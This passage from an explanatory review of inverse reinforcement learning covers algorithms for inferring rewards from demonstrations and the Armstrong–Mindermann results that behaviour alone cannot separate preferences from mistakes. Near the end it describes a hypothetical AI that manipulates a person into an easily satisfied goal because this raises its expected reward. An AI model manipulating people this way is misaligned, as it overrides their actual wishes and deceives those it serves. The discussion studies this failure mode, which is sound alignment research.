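# Whether learning from demonstration can recover what a human wants when the demonstrator is imperfect or has goals at several levels

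## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that use a record of someone's behaviour to infer what that person, the demonstrator, wants. They represent those wants as a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each situation and action. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first machine-learning algorithms for it.

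The original appeal of inferring goals from behaviour was practical. A machine can learn a task by trial and error if someone supplies the reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, which involves trading speed against following distance, pedestrians, lane changes and other factors. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted that they could assign a weight to each factor. Demonstrating good driving is easier than specifying those weights. Economists had reached the same idea for a different purpose, estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices to predict how behaviour would change under a new tax or price. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields now use closely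 related mathematics. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe a more ambitious use from AI safety. The proposal, associated mainly with Russell, is that AI systems could use IRL to learn human values, since nobody observes those values directly. The demonstrators would be ordinary people, who make mistakes and do many things only as a means to something else. Whether IRL can recover what such people want is a harder question than whether it can reproduce a taxi driver's route, and the answer depends on the details of the inference.

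### Planning, and planning in reverse

Suppose a person leaves home in the morning for coffee, in a town with two cafés. The standard description of her situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). Its states are the places she might be (home, each street corner and each café), and its actions are the directions she can walk from each place. A transition function gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. For example, walking north nearly always takes her to the next corner north, but occasionally a closed pavement leaves her where she was. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on where she is and what she does, not on how she got there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

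The last part is the reward function, which might subtract one point for each block she walks and add five for a coffee. A policy is a rule that gives the action she takes in each state, or the probability of each action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one walk.

Planning starts with a reward function and finds the best policy for it. For any reward function R, Q\*(s, a) is the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q\* in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a Markov decision process without its reward function, along with trajectories or a policy, and looks for the reward function that produced them. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives Russell's original list of what the observer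 needs: measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of what the agent could perceive, and a model of the environment.

A person's walk to a distant café is strong evidence about her taste in coffee if she chooses carefully, but almost none if she is wandering. The observer therefore needs a demonstrator model, an assumed rule for how a reward function produces behaviour. The main inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods differ largely in the rule they assume and in how they choose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour.

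### From perfect choice to matched behaviour

Ng and Russell assumed a demonstrator who acts optimally. If the observed policy always takes action a₁ (the labels can differ from state to state), they proved that it is optimal exactly when the reward vector R, which lists the reward of every state, satisfies

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

for every alternative action a. The matrices P₁ and Pₐ hold the transition probabilities under the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. The expression reads from right to left. Multiplying R by (I − γP₁)⁻¹ gives the long-run value of each state for someone who keeps to the observed policy. Multiplying by P₁ − Pₐ then gives the expected gain from taking the observed action now instead of the alternative. The condition requires that this gain never fall below zero.

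Many reward functions make the observed policy optimal, including the one that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. To pick one, Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, an approach called maximum margin. According to *Learning from humans*, Jordan Alexander's explainer in The Gradient, they bounded the size of the rewards so that the margin could not grow without limit, and added a penalty that pushes most rewards to zero. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the reward. The preference for wide margins and sparse rewards is a heuristic with no support in the observed behaviour.

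Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the demonstrator without identifying the true reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a state, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) might record which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit something. A policy's feature expectations, μ, are the expected discounted sums of these features over time, so the policy's value is w · μ. If the learner finds a policy whose μ is within ε of the demonstrator's, and w has length at most 1, then the two policies' values differ by at most ε, whatever the true weights are.

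Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and searches for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats, until no weights give the demonstrator a lead of more than ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a bounded number of rounds. They also proved that, with k features, a number of demonstrations equal to

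2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

is enough to come within ε of the demonstrator's performance with probability at least 1 − δ.

Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that sought them out, and the learned policies recognisably reproduced every style. The learned weights mostly made sense too, with −0.08 on collisions for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one. The nasty style was matched less closely, as the learned driver hit cars a little more often than the human had (0.133 against 0.117 on the paper's collision measure) and kept more to the right-hand lane. But Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that their guarantee covers performance and leaves open whether the weights are the demonstrator's own. That guarantee may be enough for a self-driving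 car on the same motorway, but it is weaker as evidence of what the driver wanted.

### Letting the demonstrator make mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir treated the problem as one of weighing evidence. In their account the observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before seeing anything, and updates it with each observed action. That requires a probability for the action under each candidate, and the rule they chose has become a standard one in the field. It goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality:

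P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ open to the demonstrator. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and β expresses how reliably the person picks them. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows without limit she always takes the best action. In between, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities around:

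P(R | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R) × P(R) / P(behaviour).

If the demonstrator's policy does not change over time, the probability of a record of behaviour is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

The café town illustrates the formula. Suppose the walk to the near café reduces the person's utility by 1 and the walk to the far one reduces it by 3, with no discounting. Under hypothesis H1, she values the coffee at both cafés at 5, so her net utility is 4 from the near café and 2 from the far one. Under H2, she values the far café's coffee at 8 and the near one's at 5, so her net utility is 5 from the far café and 4 from the near one. The observer initially considers the hypotheses equally likely, then sees her walk to the far café once.

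| Assumed reliability | Chance of the far trip under H1 | Chance of the far trip under H2 | Probability of H2 after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

With β = 1, the far trip would be an unlikely mistake under H1, so it is strong evidence for H2. With β = 0.2, she might well have made the trip even under H1, so it is weaker evidence. The two rows have the same walk, hypotheses and prior, and differ only in her assumed reliability.

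The difference can change what a learner should do. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, to minimise expected loss, a learner should plan for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a robot fetches her coffee and faces the same penalties for walking. At β = 1, the far café's coffee is worth 7.6 on average, or 4.6 after the walk, and the robot should go there. At β = 0.2, it is worth 6.7, or 3.7 after the walk, and the robot should go to the near café. At β = 0.2, the robot would have to see her make three far trips in a row before that decision changed, and six to be as confident as it is after a single trip at β = 1.

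Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on randomly generated MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of deliberately imperfect simulated demonstrator. One had stopped learning a little short of the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered more accurate rewards and better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. That algorithm is a special case of the Bayesian method in which the demonstrator is optimal, the whole policy is known and the prior favours rewards near zero.

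Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always takes the action that is best for her. Her choices look random because she responds to things the observer cannot see, such as a friend waiting at the far café. On this interpretation, a low β reflects the observer's ignorance rather than her mistakes. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, and an impossibility result from 2018 shows how hard it is to tell error from preference.

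### Whole paths instead of single steps

Applying the Boltzmann rule one action at a time can give equally good routes different probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a small road map in which three equally good routes lead from A to B. At the first junction, one road is a route by itself, while the other splits later into two. Applied at each junction, the rule gives the first route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. On other maps, the best policy may not even be the most probable one.

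Their alternative assigns probabilities to complete paths. Where actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(θ · f), where f adds up the features along the path and θ holds the reward weights. Equally rewarding paths are now equally likely, and better ones exponentially more so. The form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the distributions over paths whose average features match the demonstrations, Ziebart and colleagues take the one that is otherwise as uncommitted as possible. This settles a question that feature matching leaves open, because many different mixtures of behaviour can produce the same averages. (For a single choice between two complete routes, as in the café example, the two rules agree.)

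"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its model on real drivers, using twelve weeks of GPS records from 25 taxis around Pittsburgh. The records covered more than 100,000 miles of travel on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The paper discarded trips that were too short, circular or noisy, trained the model on a fifth of the rest, and used it to predict the other 7,403 routes from their start and end points. On average, the maximum entropy model's most likely path shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action Boltzmann model, 75.3% for a margin-based method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gains are statistically significant but rather small, and the fastest-route rule needs no inference about preferences.

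These figures measure how well routes are predicted. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel-behaviour models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences. A reward function that reproduces today's traffic can still give a planner wrong predictions about the effects of a toll or road closure.

### Copying the behaviour or recovering the goal

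Learning from demonstration includes both imitating behaviour and inferring the goal behind it. Imitation learning fits a policy directly to the demonstrations, so that the system does what the demonstrator did in each state. It needs no reward function and no account of why the person acted. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can also be used for imitation, and that it then hardly matters whether the inferred reward is the true one as long as the resulting behaviour is good. Whether the reward is correct matters a great deal when the purpose is to learn what a person wants.

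A copied policy is unreliable in situations the demonstrations don't cover. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, a learner that repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one and moved at random everywhere else needed far more demonstrations than their reward-based method to approach the expert's performance. Changes in the world are a worse problem. If the road to the far café closes, a record of left and right turns gives no guidance, while someone who knows what she likes about the place can plan a new route or pick a similar café. This is why Ng and Russell describe the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes a more modest claim, that a learned reward carries over unchanged to an agent with the same environment and goals and remains a useful starting point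 when the circumstances differ mildly. Economic policy provides an example. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation over the years that past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Researchers estimated what Danish car owners want and used those estimates to compute their choices under tax rates the country had never tried.

Recovering the goal could also let a machine do better than its teacher. Imitation can at best match human performance, as Rohin Shah notes in *What is ambitious value learning?*, but a system that has learned what people care about, and is more capable than they are, could serve those concerns better than they do. In the café example, suppose H2 is true and β = 1. The person goes to the near café 27% of the time, against her own interest, and averages 4.73 points a trip. A perfect copy of her policy makes the same mistakes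 and gets the same average. A planner that knows her reward function goes to the far café every time and gets 5 points.

Inferring a goal can also do worse than copying. Suppose instead that H1 is true and the one observed trip was a slip. A perfect copy of her long-run habits still goes mostly to the near café and averages 3.76, while a planner acting on H2 goes to the far café every morning and gets 2. Copying adds no mistakes beyond those the demonstrator already makes, but a planner with the wrong goal repeats its error every time, which is why so much depends on the assumptions behind the inference.

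### What the inference takes for granted

The standard methods share five assumptions. A mismatch between the assumed model of the demonstrator and how the person really acts is called misspecification.

One assumption is that the demonstrator chooses nearly optimally. She tries to maximise her total reward, and her errors are random and become rarer the more reward they lose. Ramachandran and Amir note that this rules out, for instance, trying bad options in order to learn about them. Skalse and Abate point out two more conventions that usually go unstated. One is exponential discounting, under which each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. The other is risk neutrality, under which a certain 4 points and an even chance of 0 or 8 are worth the same to her.

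The observer assumes that the demonstrator knows what state she is in and how the world responds to her actions, and that they share the same model of the world. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person walks to a café, unaware that it has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew it was closed has to explain the trip by some other wish, perhaps for a walk.

Inferring a goal from behaviour assumes that the observer knows which actions were available to the demonstrator, because a choice is informative only when compared with the alternatives she passed up. If the observer wrongly thinks an action was available, her failure to take it looks like a strong dislike. The inference also assumes that the record of her behaviour is already divided into states and actions. Instruments in a car can log steering and braking in that form, but an observer watching a video of someone parking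 has to work out the actions.

These methods assume that one fixed reward function lies behind everything the demonstrator is observed to do. The Bayesian model also assumes a fixed policy, so what she does in a state never depends on what happened earlier. Ziebart and colleagues went further and fitted a single set of weights to all 25 taxi drivers and every destination. The basic methods also assume that she chooses one step at a time, without bundling steps into skills such as "drive to work", which researchers call options.

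The final assumption is that the features, which are the observer's description of each state, include everything she cares about in a form the reward function can use. Abbeel and Ng observe that a separate feature for every pair of state and action would make this assumption harmless, because the features could then express any reward function, but a description that large soon becomes unmanageable. They also prove that the loss in performance grows at most in proportion to the largest gap, in any state, between the true reward and a weighted sum of the features. Small omissions therefore do limited harm, but the guarantee is weak for larger ones. Suppose she walks to the far café for its quiet back room, and the observer has recorded only prices and distances. No weighting of those two features can represent the back room, and the best available fit may be that she enjoys paying more.

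## Can behaviour alone separate mistakes from preferences?

The methods described so far fix a demonstrator model in advance and then infer the reward. An observer would do better to use the person's behaviour to learn both what she wants and where she goes wrong in pursuing it. In a 2015 essay, "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the most favourable version of this task. The observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano thought that even this problem was wide open.

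The table records everything she does, which is enough to copy her. To do better than her, a machine has to identify which entries are mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. If she walks to the far café on three mornings out of ten, those trips might be mistakes or might reflect a taste for variety. More data on her behaviour cannot help, because the table already contains all of it. Testing how well a model predicts her behaviour cannot help either, because the most accurate model would reproduce her mistakes too. Any difference between the machine's behaviour and hers comes from its model of her errors, which is why Christiano calls that model "the main affair".

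Christiano made an exception for narrow domains, where people are nearly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. Driving from one place to another is such a case, consistent with the successes with taxi routes, but designing a city or running a company is not. Rohin Shah argues in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that only imitating people in those harder cases has its own risk. If safe methods only match human performance, economic incentives will probably lead people to use unsafe ones that exceed it.

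### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017, final version 2018) formalised the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the demonstrator model a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains everything between what a person wants and what she does, including her habits, biases and limited foresight. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) is exactly the policy she follows. Like Christiano, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment.

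The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. A planner that ignores the reward and always returns π is enough to prove this. Any planner that can return π also does so for at least one reward function. A demonstrator's behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions and few planners, only those that can never return π.

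The Bayesian method runs into the same difficulty, because the probability of the behaviour given a reward function is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p. Without a prior P(p) over planners, this quantity is undefined. Ramachandran and Amir avoided the difficulty by putting all the probability on one planner, the Boltzmann rule.

Very different explanations can fit the same behaviour. For example, a woman at a junction can walk to a near café or a far one. The counter is the same in both, and she can order coffee or cake. She always walks to the far café and orders coffee. Her friends would say that she likes coffee and would be happier at the near café, but keeps going to the far one out of habit. The top row of the table gives their explanation, and the other rows fit her behaviour equally well.

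| Planner | Reward function | Best choices under that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual: always walks to the far café, then orders the item with the higher reward | 1 for the near café, 1 for coffee, 0 otherwise | Near café, coffee |
| Indifferent: far café and coffee, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the far café, 1 for coffee, 0 otherwise | Far café, coffee |
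| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the far café, −1 for coffee, 0 otherwise | Near café, cake |
| Habitual, reversed: always walks to the far café, then orders the item with the lower reward | −1 for the near café, −1 for coffee, 0 otherwise | Far café, cake |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate, and they can construct all three for any policy. The greedy pair simply awards a point for whatever she did. Between them, the five rows recommend every possible combination of café and order. Watching her in more towns would not necessarily help, since the same constructions work for her behaviour in all of them. (Some ambiguity remains even with a perfect demonstrator, but varied environments can remove most of it.)

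How much could an assistant lose by acting on the wrong explanation? Armstrong and Mindermann answer with a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for corrupted reward signals. Regret is the value lost through not following the best policy, and rewards here lie between −1 and 1. For any policy π the assistant might follow,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R),

where the maximum on the left is over all reward functions R and the one on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′. In other words, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

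The reason is that the better a policy does under a reward function, the worse it does under that function's negative. For the reward function that allows the greatest regret, a policy's regrets under the function and its negative always add up to that maximum, so at least one of them must be half the maximum or more. In the café example, a wrong choice can lose 2 points at the junction and 2 at the counter, so the worst regret is 4. An assistant that tosses a coin at each choice can expect to lose at most 2, and no other way of using her behaviour can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

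A similar limit applies to personal archives, such as years of someone's messages. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would produce any given archive with equal probability but call for different actions. Any procedure that uses only the archive will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of those worlds, however long the archive grows. The paper adds that this does not make learning personal preferences impossible. The limit matters only if both worlds are worth taking seriously, and a world in which an anti-greedy coffee drinker picks whatever they like least does not seem to be.

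### Why simplicity does not help

Machine learning has many "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method works well on every conceivable problem. Researchers usually get around them with Occam's razor, the assumption that simpler explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann claim that this assumption is not enough to separate a person's mistakes from their preferences using behaviour alone.

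Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Consider the shortest program for the simplest planner-reward pair that fits a person's behaviour. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into a program for her policy. A second short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair. In the indifferent pair, the planner returns this policy whatever the reward, and every reward is zero. In the greedy pair, the reward gives a point to whatever the policy does, and the planner picks the action with the most points, which takes a few lines of code. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits her behaviour.

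Reversing signs adds even less to the length of an explanation. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two reversals cancel. The last row of the café table is the first row with both signs reversed. So even if an observer found the right explanation, another of almost the same length would fit the behaviour equally well and have the opposite reward function. An assistant that adopted this other explanation would work against everything the woman wanted.

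Changing the measure of simplicity makes little difference. One could count a program's running time as well as its length, because a brain has to work quickly, but the indifferent pair takes no longer to run than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the greedy and anti-greedy pairs also pass this test, provided that the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward would still admit some degenerate pairs, because each has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs but still admit hybrids, such as a person who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

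### How much of this is proved?

The regret bound and the existence of a planner for every reward are theorems. The simplicity results are also proved, but only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call a c-reasonable language. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language is c-reasonable if the conversions above never add more than c symbols. The results can fail in other languages, such as one designed so that the friends' explanation is written "0" and every other explanation takes millions of symbols. Nobody has an agreed definition of a reasonable language, which leaves a gap in the formal argument. Such a language would not help an observer much, though, because they would have to know the right explanation already to give it the short name.

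A more serious gap concerns the word "slightly". Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so one that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. If the friends' explanation were the simplest, it could be far more probable than the degenerate pairs even if they were only slightly more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to show that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. They call this a conjecture, and their case for it is mostly qualitative.

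Part of that case rests on how detailed human error is. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation of someone's behaviour has to specify the size of such effects in every situation. The degenerate pairs don't, because the greedy person never errs and the anti-greedy person always does.

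Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that much of this detail comes from whoever is judging. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answer is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change what people say about their own values. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for extracting preferences from behaviour, but none has won general agreement.

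These points show that the reasonable explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest description of the behaviour itself, which is what the conjecture requires. The laws of nature and the initial state of the universe, for example, determine what would have happened in experiments that nobody ran, so they contain more information than the record of what did happen. They may still be the shortest way to write that record down. Similarly, if a person's behaviour is the product of goals and a flawed way of pursuing them, those goals and flaws might be the shortest description of it. The degenerate pairs, which contain the whole policy, would then be slightly longer. The conjecture is unproven but still plausible, because there is no reason evolution would have produced brains that cleanly separate goals from planning.

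The same behaviour can fit a person who seeks benefits or one who tries to avoid them and fails. Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first explanation, because a program that looks for the lowest number in a list is as short as one that looks for the highest. Assuming that people generally do better than chance at getting what they want would exclude the second explanation. It would not exclude an explanation in which the person tries to avoid benefits and fails only at junctions, and seeks them successfully elsewhere, because that person could still do better than chance overall.

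### People understand each other well enough

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly infer each other's wishes and mostly get them right, but their theorems apply to human observers too. They conclude that people who agree about what someone wants must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not get from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions" cover which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

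In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong suggests that evolution gave people very similar assumptions about human nature, so programmers can often rely on their own. His example is a company that wants to remove clickbait, roughly defined as material people are likely to click on but would not ultimately want to see. Its programmers choose examples, label the clear cases among the posts the system picks out, correct its errors and audit the results. Engineers would build a dog detector the same way, but "dog" is a fairly objective category, while "would not ultimately want to see" is a judgement about someone's preferences. Each correction therefore adds a little of the programmers' own view of human nature. Armstrong expects trouble when the system meets unfamiliar material, or users whose assumptions differ from the programmers'.

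The commenter Veedrac raised a deeper objection, which Armstrong answers in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. Veedrac argued that the theorems treat people as arbitrary programs, whereas a real person is a physical system with feelings who does in fact prefer a happy life to one of agony. Similarly, a temperature scale can run upwards or downwards, but some things are still hotter than others. Armstrong replies that preferences are an interpretation that people place on one another, which feels like a fact because human empathy makes it so easy. A superintelligent AI could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational. In his view, it would not be wrong, because it would lack only the human way of dividing behaviour into goals and errors.

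The theorems concern behaviour, whereas Veedrac appeals to what happens inside a person, and that might well rule out explanations that her behaviour leaves open. But an observer who discovers that some state of her brain is agony must still assume that agony counts against an outcome. Almost everyone would grant that assumption, though it does not come from behaviour.

Asking the person does not avoid the problem either, because her answers are also behaviour and could be mistaken. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant suggests that an AI should first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and infer everything else from lives of that kind. Shah points out that this assumes people may be wrong in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. He considers this assumption better than most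 models of error, but it could still be wrong. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but they might be better off hearing an AI's arguments about what they care about.

### Could a theory of the mind supply the planner?

If behaviour alone cannot identify the planner, assumptions from psychology might help. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a list of known biases would be enough, since it might omit important ones. Learning the biases from data without constraints runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. They favour resource rationality, the idea that apparently irrational behaviour is often a sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. An observer could apply this idea by giving more prior weight to planners that need little computation, and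 they suggest that such a prior "may avoid" the impossibility result.

Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea. They thought it would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". The second objection applies to theories that explain biases as the best behaviour for an ancestral environment, but it is weaker against a prior that assumes only limits on thinking, whatever the goals.

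Such a prior excludes some of the strange explanations. It rules out the anti-greedy planner, because carefully choosing the worst action doesn't save effort. The indifferent planner is also hard to defend, since any effort is wasted when there is nothing to gain. But the prior doesn't exclude the greedy pair, because someone who is rewarded for doing exactly what she does is perfectly rational and hardly needs to plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise the same difficulty in another form. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges might like apples more, or might value only that exact sequence of purchases. Excluding the second explanation requires an assumption about what people want, as well as the one about how they think.

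Even a precise theory of limited attention leaves a range of possible preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that a person weighs the benefit of better information against the cost of acquiring it. The paper derives linear inequalities that her choices across several environments satisfy if and only if they fit the theory. This makes the theory testable, unlike the bare assumption that some planner turns her preferences into choices. But the inequalities give a set of possible utilities and attention costs, not a single estimate of each.

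Cognitive science could also examine the planner directly, by studying how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but Bob has been betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it.

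However, reading the code only helps if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning, and neurons have no labels. In *Figuring out what Alice wants non human Alice*, Armstrong argues that looking inside the agent avoids the impossibility result when combined with a normative assumption about which internal states count as preferences. Philosophers have studied much the same problem since the 1970s under the name "radical interpretation". David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes David Lewis's version, in which an interpreter starts out knowing nothing about what a man called Karl believes, wants or means, and may use all the physical facts about him, including facts about his internal mechanisms, to work these out.

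Christiano was less hopeful about what such research would find. The most principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone trying to serve human wishes wants to know. He thought progress in cognitive science could solve the problem, but was more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined".

### How few assumptions would be enough?

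Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that, with a few normative assumptions about planners and rewards, a learner could infer the rest from data. Armstrong later restated the impossibility result in several ways in *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*. One version is that no simple definition separates a bias from a preference unless it connects with human judgement. He described the open question as how much supervision or how many assumptions a learner needs.

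Rawat and Rust explain that choices alone cannot jointly determine a person's rewards, her beliefs and how much she discounts the future. However, economists can sometimes infer beliefs by making a strong assumption about the reward. The rules of tennis define success, so a player serving in a match presumably wants to win the game, and researchers can safely set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. If they also place some restrictions on the form her beliefs can take, they can infer what she believes about her chances with different serves.

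An observer who assumes less about the demonstrator can infer less about what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a demonstrator who is still learning, and assumes only that her average regret shrinks towards zero over time. Under that assumption, an observer can in general learn only which action she prefers in each state. For example, the observer could learn that she prefers the near café, but not how far she would walk if it closed. If the observer instead assumes Boltzmann rationality, the paper bounds the largest error in the inferred reward, and the bound depends on how often she visits each state. The extra information comes from her mistakes, because the Boltzmann model relates how often she makes a mistake to how much reward she loses by it.

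Even if a demonstrator is perfectly rational, an observer who doesn't know its beliefs can't always predict what it would choose in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI that always chooses the treatment it expects to work best, and whose successes and failures the observer can see. They construct two sets of beliefs about how treatment, blood pressure and disease are related, both of which fit the observed record exactly. When a second drug holds the patient's blood pressure at a fixed level, the two sets favour different treatments.

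Armstrong's attempt at a sufficient set of assumptions begins with "partial preferences". As *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the plan, these are simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The system sorts them into levels, with preferences about preferences at the top, and combines them from the top down into a single utility function. Every stage needs a rule for what counts and how much, so the plan still depends on many normative assumptions.

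Even assumptions that make the wrong explanations unlikely may not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI that can either leave a person alone or manipulate her into pursuing a different goal, as an extreme form of advertising might. Suppose the AI assigns 99% probability to the theory that her original goal is the real one and 1% to the theory that she truly wants whatever she ends up pursuing. Leaving her alone is worth 5 points on either theory. Manipulating her into a goal that is very easy to satisfy is worth 200 points on the second theory and 4 on the first. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 4 = 5.96, which is more than 5, so an AI that maximises expected reward will manipulate her.

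## How far does the answer depend on the assumed model of the demonstrator?

An observer who cannot learn the demonstrator model from behaviour has to assume one, and no simple model matches a real person exactly. Ideally, an almost correct model would still give an almost correct reward function, but two mathematical results on this question seem to conflict. Skalse and Abate proved that some errors in the model, however small, can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that under certain conditions the error in the reward shrinks along with the error in the model. Part of the apparent conflict comes from an ambiguity that exists even when the model is exactly right.

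### What a correct model leaves open

Most IRL methods assume one of three kinds of demonstrator: optimal, Boltzmann or causal-entropy. A causal-entropy demonstrator, a later form of Ziebart's maximum entropy model, chooses the policy that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ (R + αH) ],

where the entropy H measures how evenly she spreads her choices over the actions in a state, and α sets how much that counts. Skalse and Abate defend this as a rough picture of limited planning. Suppose a train journey with several changes is slightly faster than the direct train, provided that she makes every connection. Someone who can't rely on carrying out a delicate plan may well take the direct train.

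*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that even complete knowledge of the policy does not single out one reward function, whichever model the observer picks. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which reward functions remain possible under each of the three models. They let the reward depend on the state an action leads to, so R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′.

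One change that leaves behaviour alone is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), a "potential", to every state and sets

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

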